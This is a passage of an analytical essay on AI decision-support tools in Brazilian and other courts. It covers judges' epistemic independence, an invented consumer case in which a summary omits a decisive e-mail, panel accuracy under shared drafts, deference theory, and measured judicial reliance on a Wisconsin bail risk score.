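# AI decision support in courts: what judges can lose in knowledge and agency, and the rules meant to prevent it

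## Decision-support tools in courts and what the law asks of a judge

Decision support in courts is software that gives a judge a score, a search result, a summary, a recommendation or a draft, while the judge formally decides the case. Some criminal courts in the United States use statistical scores to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Courts in Brazil, which have reported well over a hundred projects of this kind, use software to match appeals with precedents, summarize case files and draft judgments. In all these uses the judge still signs the decision and answers for it. The concern is how well a judge knows a case after learning about it through software, and how far the decision is still the judge's own.

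### What reaches the judge

To decide a case, a judge establishes what happened, finds the law that applies, works out what that law means for the facts, and writes a decision with reasons. Judges seldom take these steps in strict order. Decision-support tools differ in which step they affect, and this is easiest to see from what each tool gives the judge.

A risk score is a statistical estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. Its developers find which recorded facts in past cases correlated with the outcome and turn them into a formula, and the judge receives a number or a label such as "high". The score informs only one step of the decision, the prediction about the defendant, though bail or a sentence may depend on that prediction. In *Artificial Intelligence In Brazilian Courts*, Depieri and Meier describe a similar tool under development at the state court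 of Ceará. It uses a standard questionnaire and old case records to estimate whether a woman who has suffered domestic violence will suffer it again. They found no public information about its accuracy.

Search tools affect the step of finding the law. Brazil's highest court, the Supreme Federal Court, has used one called Victor since 2018. Under a procedure named "general repercussion", the court settles a legal issue once and lower courts apply the ruling to every case that depends on it. Victor compares incoming appeals with the 27 most common of these issues and suggests a match to the clerks. *Courting AI* (Belli, Nunes and colleagues, 2026) reports the court's own figures of 95% accuracy and some 22,000 working hours saved per semester. It also notes that clerks used to ask which issue, if any, an appeal depends on, and now mostly ask whether it depends on the one Victor suggests. Belli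 and colleagues think people are well suited to checking this, and they are probably right when it comes to catching wrong matches. But a clerk who is busy checking Victor's suggestion has little reason to consider issues it did not suggest.

Summaries affect what a judge learns about the facts of a case. They usually come from a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text that can write summaries, arguments and drafts. The best-known danger is that such models sometimes invent things. Belli and colleagues add that even an accurate summary can do harm, because all the facts matter to the judge's own view of the case and a summary leaves some out.

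Judges have always worked from summaries by their clerks, but a judge knows her clerks. In Folhapress' *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle* (2026), Fabiana Alves Rodrigues, a federal judge in Guarulhos who discourages her staff from using AI, explained that when people do the work by hand, she knows each one's weaknesses and where to look harder, whereas text from an AI tool may look fine but be invented.

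A draft decision contains a version of the facts, a choice of law, an argument and a result. It is the fullest form of what the following sections call a proposal, meaning any output that suggests how to decide a case or part of it. How much of the judge's work a draft takes over depends on when the judge asks for it. Guilherme Madeira Dezem, a São Paulo judge, told Folhapress that he reads the file and decides before he has a chatbot write a draft from one of his earlier model judgments. He refuses to discuss the merits with it beforehand because he thinks that would bias him. His colleague Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho sometimes enters just a general prompt in repetitive claims, so the chatbot makes the first attempt at deciding as well as writing the draft. He and his team then check the result against the file.

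### The duties that stay with the judge

Article 93, IX, of the Brazilian Constitution requires judges to give reasons for every decision, and a decision without them is void. Under article 371 of the 2015 Code of Civil Procedure, the judge must assess the evidence in the file, whichever party produced it, and state in the decision why that evidence was convincing.

Article 489, paragraph 1, then lists defects that make a decision count as unreasoned, however long it is. A judge falls short by:

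- quoting or paraphrasing a statute without explaining its bearing on the case;
- using vague legal concepts without explaining why they apply here;
- giving reasons that would justify any other decision just as well;
- leaving unanswered an argument that could overturn the conclusion;
- invoking a precedent without identifying the grounds it rests on and showing that the case fits them;
- departing from a precedent that a party relied on without showing that the case differs or that the courts have abandoned the precedent.

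These articles do not forbid judges from having help. A clerk may write the first draft of a judgment, and nothing in the articles treats software differently. Article 371 requires the judge to assess the evidence in the file, so a summary may guide the judge's reading but cannot replace that evidence. A search tool can find a precedent, but somebody still has to compare the precedent's grounds with the case.

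A court of appeal can check whether a decision complies with article 489 by reading it. For most of legal history, this was also a fair test of whether someone had thought about the case, because it was hard to write a specific answer to each argument without thinking about it. An LLM can produce such answers in seconds, so a decision can now look properly reasoned even though no person assessed the evidence. This makes it much harder to check compliance with the duty under article 371 from the text alone.

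### The National Council of Justice and the caseload

The National Council of Justice (CNJ) sets the rules for these tools. A constitutional amendment created it in 2004, and article 103-B of the Constitution governs it. *Continuities and disruptions in the National Council of Justice's strategy* (Hedler, 2024) describes a council of fifteen members, nine of them judges and the rest prosecutors, lawyers and two legal experts whom Congress selects. The president of the Supreme Federal Court chairs it. The CNJ supervises the courts' administration and finances, issues regulations, publishes statistics and disciplines judges, but it does not decide cases.

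Its interest in AI comes from the number of cases. Brazil's courts began 2026 with 75,011,830 pending cases, down from 84.4 million in 2023, according to CNJ data in Brasil 247's *Fachin defende uso de IA no Judiciário*. A software company's announcement, Estado de Minas' *IA mapeia teses dos tribunais e responde no chat do advogado* (2026), cites CNJ figures of 40.9 million new cases in 2025 and an average of 2,366 cases closed per judge, against 252 in Europe. The Brazilian average is more than nine cases a day over 250 working days. Luís Roberto Barroso, then head of both the CNJ and the Supreme Federal Court, called AI a "matter of survival" for this reason in 2024, as reported in Folha de Pernambuco's *Uso de inteligência artificial no Judiciário ainda é pouco frequente*. Corcioli told Folhapress that he moved to a civil court only because he was ready to work with AI, given the volume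 and repetition there.

It is not clear that AI has already shortened the queue. Brazilian courts closed 44.5 million cases in 2025, more than they received, according to a legal yearbook cited in Veja's *Judiciário brasileiro alcança recorde de produtividade em 2025* (2026). The yearbook's two main explanations are electronic files and stronger precedents, not AI.

Hedler finds that the CNJ tried to contain the risks by keeping the decision itself out of automation and presenting the tools as an administrative change. Administration and decision were easier to separate when the tools sorted documents. A summary becomes part of the judging once a judge takes the facts from it, even though it looks like office work. The CNJ's more recent classification reflects this by placing summaries and drafts together under "direct support to judicial activity".

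Article 17 of the CNJ's Resolution 332, adopted in 2020, set a rule on the autonomy of people who use AI systems inside the courts. In 2025 the CNJ rewrote the rule as article 32 of Resolution 615, which CNJ (2025) presented as an update of the earlier text.

### How many systems, and how many judges use them

Published counts of AI in Brazilian courts differ, mostly because they cover different courts. Depieri and Meier give 140 systems in 62 courts and councils as the latest available figure, which is for 2023. The CNJ's *Pesquisa Inteligência Artificial no Judiciário 2024* (2025) reports 111 projects for 2022, 140 for 2023 and 178 for 2024. In 2024, 92 of 95 courts and councils responded.

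The newest official count, in the CNJ's *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025), is lower, at 157 projects in 43 courts. The companion report, the CNJ's *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025), shows that the survey left out the superior, electoral and military courts, so the lower count is not evidence of a retreat. The 51 courts that answered, between 6 and 18 November 2025, were all state, labour or federal courts. Of the 157 projects, 92 were in regular use and 38 in testing. The year-by-year table shows that 128 had started in 2024 or 2025 (the report's summary misprints this as 157).

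Courts could name up to five tasks for each project. The most common was summarising (69 projects), followed by classifying documents or cases (59) and generating text such as drafts, orders and judgments (56). Courts listed semantic search, which looks for meaning instead of exact words, for 37 projects. They could also name up to three goals per project, and chose speed for 105 projects and better decisions for 51. They rated 108 projects as low risk and six as high risk, and had not yet rated 40.

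These counts cover only projects that institutions run, so they leave out the many judges who pay for their own chatbot subscriptions. Veja's *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* reports that, in the newest CNJ survey, 84% of judges use AI at work and 58.6% turn to paid versions at their own expense. Among users, 67.3% use it to draft procedural documents and 66.1% to summarise files. The CNJ sent questionnaires to 1,041 judges, but Veja does not report how many replied.

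Veja compares the 84% with 13.3% in 2024. The earlier figure seems to come from the survey behind the CNJ's *O uso da Inteligência Artificial Generativa no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro* (2024). According to Folha de Pernambuco, 1,681 judges answered that survey, 9.1% of the bench, and the CNJ had drawn no sample, so the answers do not represent judges in general. About 49% of the respondents had used generative AI, and 27% had used it professionally. If the 27% is a share of the users, as the arithmetic suggests, about 13% of all respondents used it at work. Use has surely grown a great deal since then, but the two surveys' respondents differ too much for a comparison to show the size of the increase.

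The answers about conduct are even harder to interpret. In the newer survey, 97.1% of judges said they always review what the tool produces. But the CNJ disciplines judges, so they have a reason to answer "always" on its questionnaire, and that answer doesn't show how long the review took. The answers about disclosure look more candid. Among users, 62.1% said they never mention AI in their documents, and 5.5% said they always do. Those who don't mention it break no rule. According to *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA* (Queiroz, 2026), judges may choose whether to disclose their use of AI, but courts must log it internally. In November 2025, only 31% of the courts that answered the CNJ automatically logged the use of generative AI in judicial decisions.

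Data from outside Brazil are more limited. Depieri and Meier cite a 2023 UNESCO survey of 563 respondents from 96 countries, in which 44% had used AI tools for work and only 9% reported institutional guidelines on chatbots. The respondents included lawyers, prosecutors and researchers, so the 44% is not a rate for judges. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites a survey of US federal judges in which more than 60% of the 112 respondents used at least one AI tool and 30% used AI for legal research. The sample is small, and judges interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply. The surveys suggest that AI use by judges is no longer unusual, but the exact rate is uncertain outside Brazil and, to some degree, within it.

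### An invented consumer claim

Suppose a woman called Marina sues her internet provider. She wrote in March to cancel her contract, but the company kept charging her until September, and she wants the money back. The company says it never received her notice. The case file is 180 pages long, and on page 143 an email from the company's own customer service confirms that her notice arrived.

The judge's office runs the file through a tool, which produces a half-page summary. The summary includes Marina's account, the company's denial, the contract, the invoices and some screenshots from the company's records, but omits the e-mail. The tool then retrieves a precedent under which a customer owes the monthly fee until the provider receives notice, and it drafts a dismissal on the ground that Marina has not proved that the company received notice.

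Every sentence in the summary is true. The precedent is real and relevant, and Marina should win under it once the e-mail is considered. The draft identifies the precedent's grounds, explains why the case fits them and answers her main argument, so it appears to satisfy article 489. The problem is under article 371, because nobody has weighed the e-mail, the one document that decides the case.

Williams distinguishes errors of commission, which appear in the output, from errors of omission, which do not. If the tool had invented the precedent, the judge could have caught it with a quick search. But nothing in the draft points to page 143. According to Williams, the only way to find such a gap is to redo the tool's work, which here means reading the file.

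## Epistemic independence and how it can be lost

A judge has epistemic independence when their beliefs about the facts and the law rest on their own assessment of the evidence and arguments. The judge in Marina's case lacks it on one point. He believes that nothing in the file proves the company received her notice, but only because the summary mentions no such proof.

Judicial independence usually means freedom from outside pressure, which is different from epistemic independence. Satterthwaite (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, her report as the UN's Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, cites the principle that judges must decide without "improper influences, inducements, pressures, threats or interferences". Judges can have one kind of independence without the other. For example, a judge under no pressure can still sign a draft without reading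 it. Both kinds are at risk when someone outside the court controls the AI tool. Satterthwaite describes Chinese courts in which AI tools monitor and evaluate judges' decisions, which gives judges a reason to conform to the model's output. Winter (2022), in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, considers this shift of power a greater long-term threat than discrimination or opacity.

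Epistemic independence also differs from accuracy. A judge may read all 180 pages of Marina's file, mistake the e-mail on page 143 for an automatic reply, and dismiss her claim. His decision is wrong, but he assessed the case himself. If the tool drafts a judgment in Marina's favour and he signs it without reading it, he reaches the right decision without assessing the case. Courts want both independence and accuracy, and the hard cases are those in which increasing one reduces the other.

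Judges can rely on other people and still be epistemically independent. They depend on clerks, translators, lawyers and expert witnesses, and could not decide a case about a collapsed bridge without such help. When an engineer testifies, judges do not redo the calculations, but they can ask how the engineer arrived at them, hear the other side's expert and decide how far to trust each. Their beliefs then rest on their own assessment of the witnesses. Epistemic independence is therefore a matter of degree, and judges give some of it up whenever they accept a point without their own grounds for trusting its source.

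### Evidence that never reaches the judge

Marina's judge reasons well from the summary. The mistake happened earlier, when the tool left out the e-mail. Satterthwaite warns more generally that a summary that omits or plays down some of the evidence may encourage a judge to disregard it. This is one reason she finds it extremely difficult to separate tools that only assist a judge from tools that interfere with the decision.

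A judge who knows that forty pages are missing from a file can send for them, but a judge who reads only a summary cannot tell from it what was left out. Marina's lawyer could help by citing page 143 in her written argument, but only if the judge reads the argument itself and not a summary of it. People with small claims often have no lawyer to do this.

### Conclusions without their grounds

Suppose instead that the tool catches the e-mail and drafts a judgment in Marina's favor, correctly finding that the company received her notice. The judge signs it without opening the file. His belief is true, but he could not defend it if the company asked which document proves receipt. He would also be badly prepared for next month's case, in which a provider's e-mail acknowledges a complaint about slow service but does not mention cancellation. A judge who understood why Marina won would see that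 this e-mail proves less.

Tamez and Symons (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, describe understanding as the capacity to grasp the reasons, contexts and implications behind a judgment, and they regard giving reasons as central to a judge's role. A judge owes the losing party an explanation of why it lost. They mention a common retort, that airline passengers do not need to understand aerodynamics, but the comparison does not fit judges because passengers do not have to explain the flight to anyone.

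How much understanding a judge loses depends on the tool. A risk score is a number or a label, with no argument for the judge to follow. A draft from an LLM contains an argument, which a judge can understand by reading it closely. But the judge still has no reason to believe its factual premises until someone looks at the evidence. The stated reasons may also have little to do with how the model produced the result.

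Satterthwaite reports a related worry from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. If judges accept a system's results uncritically, their written reasons may no longer explain their decisions, and judges may mainly have to justify not following the system.

### One error on a whole panel

Appeals often go to a panel of judges, partly in the hope that one will catch what another missed. The mathematical basis for this hope goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that if voters decide independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a majority becomes more reliable as voters are added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains the theorem and its weak points.

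If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability 0.70, all three are right with probability 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.441, because any of the three may be the one who errs. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

If all three judges adopt the same draft, which is right with probability 0.75, each judge's probability of being right rises from 0.70 to 0.75. But the panel's falls from 0.784 to 0.75, because it now counts one opinion three times. Over 10,000 appeals, each judge would vote correctly about 500 more times, but the panel would decide about 340 more cases wrongly. A court that tested its judges only individually would miss this decline and conclude that the tool was helping.

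The example assumes that each case has two possible results, one of them right, and that the judges are equally good and vote without discussion. Whether the company received Marina's notice has a right answer, but how much money makes up for distress may not, and the calculation does not apply to questions without one.

The weakest assumption is that the judges' errors are independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes, because they see the same evidence and think with the same concepts. Judges on a panel read the same file and have had similar training. If their errors always coincided, the panel without the draft would be right with probability 0.70, and the draft would make it more accurate. On real panels, errors probably coincide only some of the time, so the loss of 3.4 percentage points could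 be smaller in practice, or turn into a gain. If the draft were right more than 78.4% of the time, even a fully independent panel would do better by adopting it.

Judges may also adopt a draft in some cases and not in others. The encyclopedia describes a classical model in which each voter copies an "opinion leader" with some probability. The table uses this model with the draft as the leader, on the assumption that a judge who does not adopt the draft decides alone, with accuracy 0.70.

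| Probability that a judge adopts the draft | Each judge is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.784 |
| 0.2 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| 0.5 | 0.725 | 0.775 |
| 0.8 | 0.740 | 0.756 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

Occasional copying makes the panel more accurate, because the draft is somewhat better than any single judge and two judges seldom copy it in the same case. Once each judge adopts it more than about a third of the time, the panel does worse than it would without the draft. If one judge always follows the draft while the other two decide for themselves, the panel is right with probability 0.805, which is higher than any result in the table. If two judges always follow it, they outvote the third, and the probability drops to 0.75.

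Judges can also share an error without copying a conclusion. Suppose Marina appeals, and three judges read the same half-page summary and then consider the case separately. All three will probably rule against her, since none of them has seen the e-mail. In the version of the theorem that allows for misleading evidence, even an enormous group is no more reliable than the evidence its members share. Discussion would not help these judges much either, because none of them knows anything the others don't, whereas a judge who had opened the file could have told the other two about page 143.

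Whether judges' opinions are independent depends on more than whether the judges influence one another. *Independent opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) distinguishes four notions of independent opinion, and which one applies depends on circumstances such as the evidence everyone sees.

The same problem can spread beyond one panel. In *O mito do juiz robô*, Salmoria and Brasil Júnior, both judges, warn of a "herd effect" in which judges, especially inexperienced or overworked ones, follow a system's suggestions uncritically. They argue from the literature and do not measure the effect. Their worry is reasonable because courts normally find mistakes when judges read the same contract clause differently, their rulings conflict, and somebody appeals. If two hundred judges take the same misreading from one tool, there is no conflict between their rulings to reveal the mistake.

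### Past rulings as raw material

Many legal AI tools learn from past rulings or search them. Suppose Marina's lawyer also argues that the precedent itself should change, so that a customer stops owing the fee on the day she sends her notice. The lawyer's reason is that only the company can make sure its inbox works. Hundreds of rulings apply the existing rule and perhaps none adopts the new one. A tool that draws on those rulings will easily find the existing rule and write a fluent defence of it, but it will have little material to support the new one.

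*Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* traces several ways this can happen. LLMs do best on patterns that are common in their training text and worse on new problems. A search tool may rank older or highly cited courts above the rest, which affects the material the model receives when it writes. Text that AI drafted for one judgment can also enter the data for later tools, making an existing skew harder to remove. The mistaken dismissal in Marina's case would become one more ruling in which a customer failed to prove notice. After enough such rulings, a tool may present failure to prove notice as the usual outcome, even though some of the files contained proof that nobody read.

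Judges whom Satterthwaite consulted worried about this in different ways. Those from common-law countries, where courts develop much of the law case by case, asked whether the law would stagnate. Those from civil-law countries, where codes are the main source of law, asked whether tools would make courts follow precedents inappropriately, including foreign ones. Re and Solow-Niederman, in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), expect AI to move courts towards "codified justice", which favours standard rules, and away from "equitable justice", their term for discretionary moral judgment.

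Precedent is meant to produce some repetition. When judges apply the same rule to similar cases, people can plan their affairs and courts treat them equally. Judges start to lose epistemic independence when a rule survives only because no judge ever seriously considered the argument against it. So far, the claim that there is a feedback loop is based on how the tools work. *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* does not measure the loop in any court, so its size is unknown.

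### The argument against reliance

The losses that concern a single judge add up to an argument that relying on a tool harms judging even when the result is correct:

1. The parties have a right to a decision that rests on the judge's own assessment of the evidence and the arguments.
2. A judge can assess only the evidence he has seen and the reasoning he can follow.
3. Summaries and drafts leave out some of the evidence, and a reader cannot tell from them what is missing or fully trace how they came about.
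4. A judge who relies on a summary or draft does not go back and recover what it left out.
5. So on some points the decision rests on the tool's output and not on the judge's assessment.
6. Where those points matter to the result, the parties do not get the decision to which they have a right.

Article 371 of Brazil's procedural code supports the claim about the parties' right, at least with regard to evidence. Satterthwaite goes further and reads the international right to an independent and impartial tribunal as a right to a human judge. Judges she consulted agreed that AI must never replace a person in making the final decision.

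The argument depends mostly on a claim about behaviour, that judges do not go back to the file. Satterthwaite speaks of a "myth of verification", because a judge who repeated the tool's work by hand would lose the time it was supposed to save. But nearly all the judges in the CNJ's survey said they always review the output, and if they meant that they return to the file, the claim is false for them.

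The argument also does not establish how often a missing point matters. In many consumer claims, half a page may well contain everything important. Errors that many judges share, and rulings that feed later rulings, also harm the courts as a whole, and would do so even if every party gave up the right in the first premise.

### The comparison with clerks

One objection is that, by this argument, most judges who have had a clerk would be at fault. Clerks read files, leave out what they consider unimportant and write drafts that judges sign. If courts accept this from clerks, they seem to have little reason to refuse it from software.

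The objection is partly right. The parties cannot have a right to a judge who personally reads every page, because busy courts have long worked without one. And a judge who signs a clerk's draft without reading it fails Marina as badly as one who signs an LLM's draft without reading it.

Tamez and Symons themselves place AI systems closer to clerks than to fellow judges. They argue that a colleague can offer "collegial pushback", which is pressure to reconsider from a trusted person with equal or greater authority, and that an AI tool cannot. But the authority requirement seems too strict. A junior clerk who has found the e-mail can tell the judge that his draft is wrong and point to page 143 as evidence, even though she has less authority than he does.

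The better reply is that a judge can find out more about a clerk than about a chatbot. He can ask the clerk why her summary leaves out the customer-service e-mails, and she may remember that she never opened that attachment. A chatbot will also answer, but it generates a new response that may not describe how it produced the summary. A judge also learns a clerk's weak spots over the years, as Rodrigues, the federal judge in Guarulhos, said of her own staff.

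Nobody can directly observe a clerk's reasoning either. Tamez and Symons admit that courts tolerate a good deal of human opacity, such as the secrecy of jury deliberations. They think this is acceptable because people have reason to trust the procedure and can identify who is responsible for the decision. That answers part of the objection, but a judge who signs a draft is responsible for it whether a clerk or an AI wrote it.

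An AI tool's errors can spread more widely than a clerk's. A clerk who tends to skip attachments affects one judge's cases, and other judges' clerks have different habits. A tool that misses attachments may miss them in every court that uses it. Its errors would still be shared across courts even if it made fewer mistakes than the average clerk.

Judges may not always know which of the two they are relying on, and their experience with a clerk is a poor guide to the reliability of text the clerk did not write. *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* recounts how two US federal judges had to withdraw and rewrite rulings after lawyers found errors in them, including invented quotations. In New Jersey, an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research. In Mississippi, a clerk had used Perplexity, another LLM-based tool, to draft an order, which mentioned parties and allegations unrelated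 to the dispute.

Comparing how often clerks and current tools leave out decisive evidence from the same files would help show whether tools make worse summaries on average. Without that comparison, the objection is a fair challenge to anyone who claims they do.

### Deferring to a better source

Another objection comes from the philosophy of authority. Joseph Raz argued that a person has legitimate authority over you if you would act better on the reasons that apply to you by following that person's directives than by following your own judgment. The directive then replaces your weighing of those reasons. Linda Zagzebski applied a similar idea to belief. If a source is more likely than you to reach the truth, its belief gives you a reason that replaces your own.

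*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an argument by Hauswald (2025) that AI can be an authority in a functional sense, because the differences in knowledge, the opacity and the deference between people and AI resemble those between people and human authorities.

The figures from the panel show why deferring can be rational. A judge working alone is right 70% of the time, and a draft is right 75% of the time. If he overrules the draft whenever he disagrees with it, he is still right only 70% of the time. If he always follows it, he is right 75% of the time. Assuming that their errors are unrelated, he and the draft disagree in 40% of cases, and the draft is right in about 56% of those. He can do better than the draft only if he can identify disagreements in which he is more likely than the draft to be right.

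Winter argues that AI can have a place in courts if it is better than human judges, even if it is imperfect, and that courts may then have an obligation to adopt it. His main evidence is a bail algorithm that Kleinberg and colleagues trained on data about 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. In simulations on more than 100,000 other cases, the algorithm's choices reduced missed court dates and re-arrests by 14.4% to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed. Alternatively, the courts could have jailed 18.5% to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime.

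This is a serious case for deference on predictions. But in bail, unlike most judging, a court can check a prediction, because it later finds out whether a defendant it released came back. Only an appeal might show whether Marina's judge decided correctly, and the appeal judges may be reading the same summary. The argument for deferring depends on knowing that the tool is the more reliable source, and a court cannot easily know that without a good check.

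A tool's average accuracy is also a poor guide to how it will perform in an unusual case. A tool that is right 75% of the time overall may do much worse when the decisive document is a single e-mail deep in the file. A judge can ask a human expert whether an odd feature of the case changes her opinion, and then assess her answer. If the judge relies on an opaque tool instead, he often cannot tell whether that feature affected the result.

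*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) sets out a less demanding kind of deference, the total evidence account. On this account, a user should treat the output of a recognised AI authority as one reason for a belief, adding it to their existing reasons rather than replacing them, and should keep assessing how reliable the system is. The judge would then treat the draft as some evidence that Marina's claim fails, but the e-mail would easily outweigh it.

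The total evidence account fits a judge's duties much better than replacement does, but to apply it he must already know something about the file and have reasons that do not come from the tool. If he reads the tool's summary, concludes that Marina has no proof and then finds that the tool's draft agrees with him, he may think he has two reasons when he has only one. In experiments by Klingbeil and colleagues, which *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* cites, people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who stayed engaged with the reasoning. Satterthwaite warns that a judge who always defers may also lose the skills needed to notice an exception.

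What is rational for each judge may be bad for the court. In the panel example, each of the three judges does better by following the draft, but together they do worse. Raz and Zagzebski ask what one person should do or believe, but a court also has to consider what happens when all its judges follow the same advice.

### Being heard by the person who decides

These replies become much weaker as tools improve. A draft that was right 95% of the time would easily beat the independent panel, and a tool that showed where each statement came from would be less opaque. Tamez and Symons consider a version of this point, that some loss in judges' standing might be worth accepting for fairer results and fewer people in prison. They answer that the benefits are currently too small, and that judges who do not understand a tool cannot spot its errors. They may be right about current tools, but better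 ones could undermine their answer.

The parties' right to be heard does not depend on accuracy in the same way. Marina came to court to put her case to someone with the power to decide it. If a tool produces the correct judgment and the judge signs it unread, she gets her money back, but nobody with that power has considered what she said. Satterthwaite quotes a 2025 Pakistani Supreme Court decision that traces the legitimacy of justice to the belief that "a fellow human has truly listened, understood and acted with conscience". She also insists that people with small claims should keep the right to a human decision, because a small sum may matter greatly to someone who needs it.

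Hearing people takes time, however, and in a crowded court others have to wait. Satterthwaite reports that many consider an AI tool that speeds up judgments an acceptable trade-off given the size of Brazil's backlog. Marina might well prefer a correct judgment this month to a careful hearing in three years.

The right to be heard is more convincing if it requires less than a full reading of every file. It could require the judge to understand, before deciding, the point on which a party's case depends and the evidence for it. A judge could meet this standard with the help of a tool that sorts documents and drafts text. In Marina's case, the judge would need to read only one page, provided that something or somebody directs the judge to it.

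## Deference to a tool and how to measure it

A judge defers to a tool when he adopts its output because the tool gave it. Court records rarely show whether this happened. They may show that a tool's draft ruling proposed dismissing a claim and that the judge dismissed it, but he might have dismissed it anyway. To tell whether the draft affected his decision, researchers have to estimate what he would have done without it. They have found ways to do this for risk scores but have barely begun to do it for drafts.

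### Four ways to respond to advice

Automation bias is trust in an output because a machine produced it. Suppose Marina's judge would have sent the half-page summary back to an intern with a question about the customer-service e-mails, but accepts the same summary from software. A researcher can test for this bias by labeling identical advice as coming from a person or a machine and checking whether people follow it more often when they think it came from a machine.

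Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or answer one sees, whatever its source. *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences*, by Englich and colleagues, is the classic legal demonstration. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) recounts that experienced legal professionals moved their sentences towards irrelevant random numbers, which in one experiment they had produced themselves by tossing two dice. Nobody trusts dice to give the right sentence, so trust cannot explain the effect. A judge who distrusts his chatbot may therefore still move towards the sum it proposes. If a draft offers Marina 2,000 reais for her distress, he might award 3,000 when he would have awarded 6,000 without seeing a figure. A warning that the tool is unreliable might correct automation bias without reducing anchoring.

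Some judges follow advice that fits their own view and disregard the rest. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites work on public officials by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who call this "selective adherence". It can look like independence, because such a judge often overrides the tool. If a severe judge follows only the severe recommendations and a lenient judge only the lenient ones, their decisions shift in opposite directions, and a study that averages them may find no effect.

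Aversion, the reverse of automation bias, means discounting good advice because it came from a machine. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) examines judges' resistance to a risk-assessment instrument in Pennsylvania. Judges are right to ignore a poor tool, so resistance counts as aversion only if the advice deserved more weight than they gave it.

The same person can show several of these responses. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted diagnosis in pathology, found both automation bias and anchoring, and the anchoring was stronger under time pressure. Participants with more professional experience relied on the system less, which protected them from its errors but may also have led them to reject some of its good advice. Pathologists' work is very different from judges', but the finding about time pressure is worrying for courts where a judge closes nine cases a day.

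### Why agreement proves little

In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, each with one right and one wrong outcome, the tool is right in 80 and the judge, working alone, is right in 70. The table shows how their answers overlap before the judge sees the tool's output.

| | Judge alone is right | Judge alone is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool is right | 58 | 22 | 80 |
| Tool is wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
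| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The judge and the tool agree in the 58 cases where both are right and in the 8 where both are wrong, since with only two possible outcomes, both must have given the same wrong answer. They therefore agree in 66 cases without the tool influencing the judge at all. An agreement rate of two thirds is thus not evidence that judges accept the tool's proposals, let alone rubber-stamp them, and an override rate of 34% is not evidence that they think for themselves.

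Now the judge sees the tool's output, which gives him a reason to change his decision only in the 34 cases where they disagree. If he always follows the tool, he corrects 22 errors and makes 12 new ones, so he is right in 80 cases. If he could tell in which disagreements the tool was right, he would be right in 92.

Over-reliance means following the tool's wrong answer in a case the judge would have decided correctly alone. He was right and the tool was wrong in 12 cases, and the over-reliance rate is the share of those in which he follows the tool. Under-reliance means keeping a wrong answer when the tool had the right one. This could happen in 22 cases, and the under-reliance rate is the share of those in which he keeps his answer. A judge who always follows the tool has an over-reliance rate of 100% and an under-reliance rate of zero, and these rates are reversed for a judge who never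 looks at it.

Suppose agreement rises from 66 to 83 once judges see the output. Seventeen decisions have changed, and this time the tool clearly did influence them. But the figure fits very different judges:

| | Errors corrected | New errors | Right in total | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concedes only when the tool is right | 17 | 0 | 87 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 22 |
| Concedes about half the time, at random | 11 | 6 | 75 | 6 of 12 | 11 of 22 |
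| Concedes mostly when the tool is wrong | 5 | 12 | 63 | 12 of 12 | 17 of 22 |

Measuring accuracy as well helps to tell these three apart, but accuracy alone can also mislead. If a judge corrects ten errors and makes ten new ones after seeing the tool's advice, he is right in 70 cases both before and after. His accuracy has not changed, but he followed the tool in ten of the twelve cases where he was right at first and the tool was wrong, and ten parties lost cases they would otherwise have won.

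Researchers cannot observe these rates directly, because a judge cannot decide the same case with and without the tool without the first decision affecting the second. They usually compare two large groups of similar cases instead, one decided with the tool and one without.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report what is, to their knowledge, the first real-world randomised trial of how a risk score affects judges in criminal cases. The trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court, or to require cash bail. The score, called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses a person's age and criminal history to rate the risk that they will miss a court date, commit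 a new crime or commit a violent one. A local formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation.

Court staff calculated the score in every case but gave the judge the printout only when the case number ended in an even digit. Only the clerk who assigned the numbers knew which number came next, so prosecutors could not choose a case's group. The analysis covers 1,891 people.

Because staff also calculated the hidden scores, the trial shows how often judges matched a recommendation they had never seen. Ordinary court statistics don't include this number. The following percentages are calculated from counts published in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

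| | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Matched when it was a signature bond | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Matched when it was cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Showing the score raised agreement with the tool by about 5.6 percentage points, to 75.5%. With a standard error of 2.0 points, the true effect is probably between 2 and 10 points. The 75.5% figure alone would overstate deference, because decisions agreed with the tool about 70% of the time even without the score.

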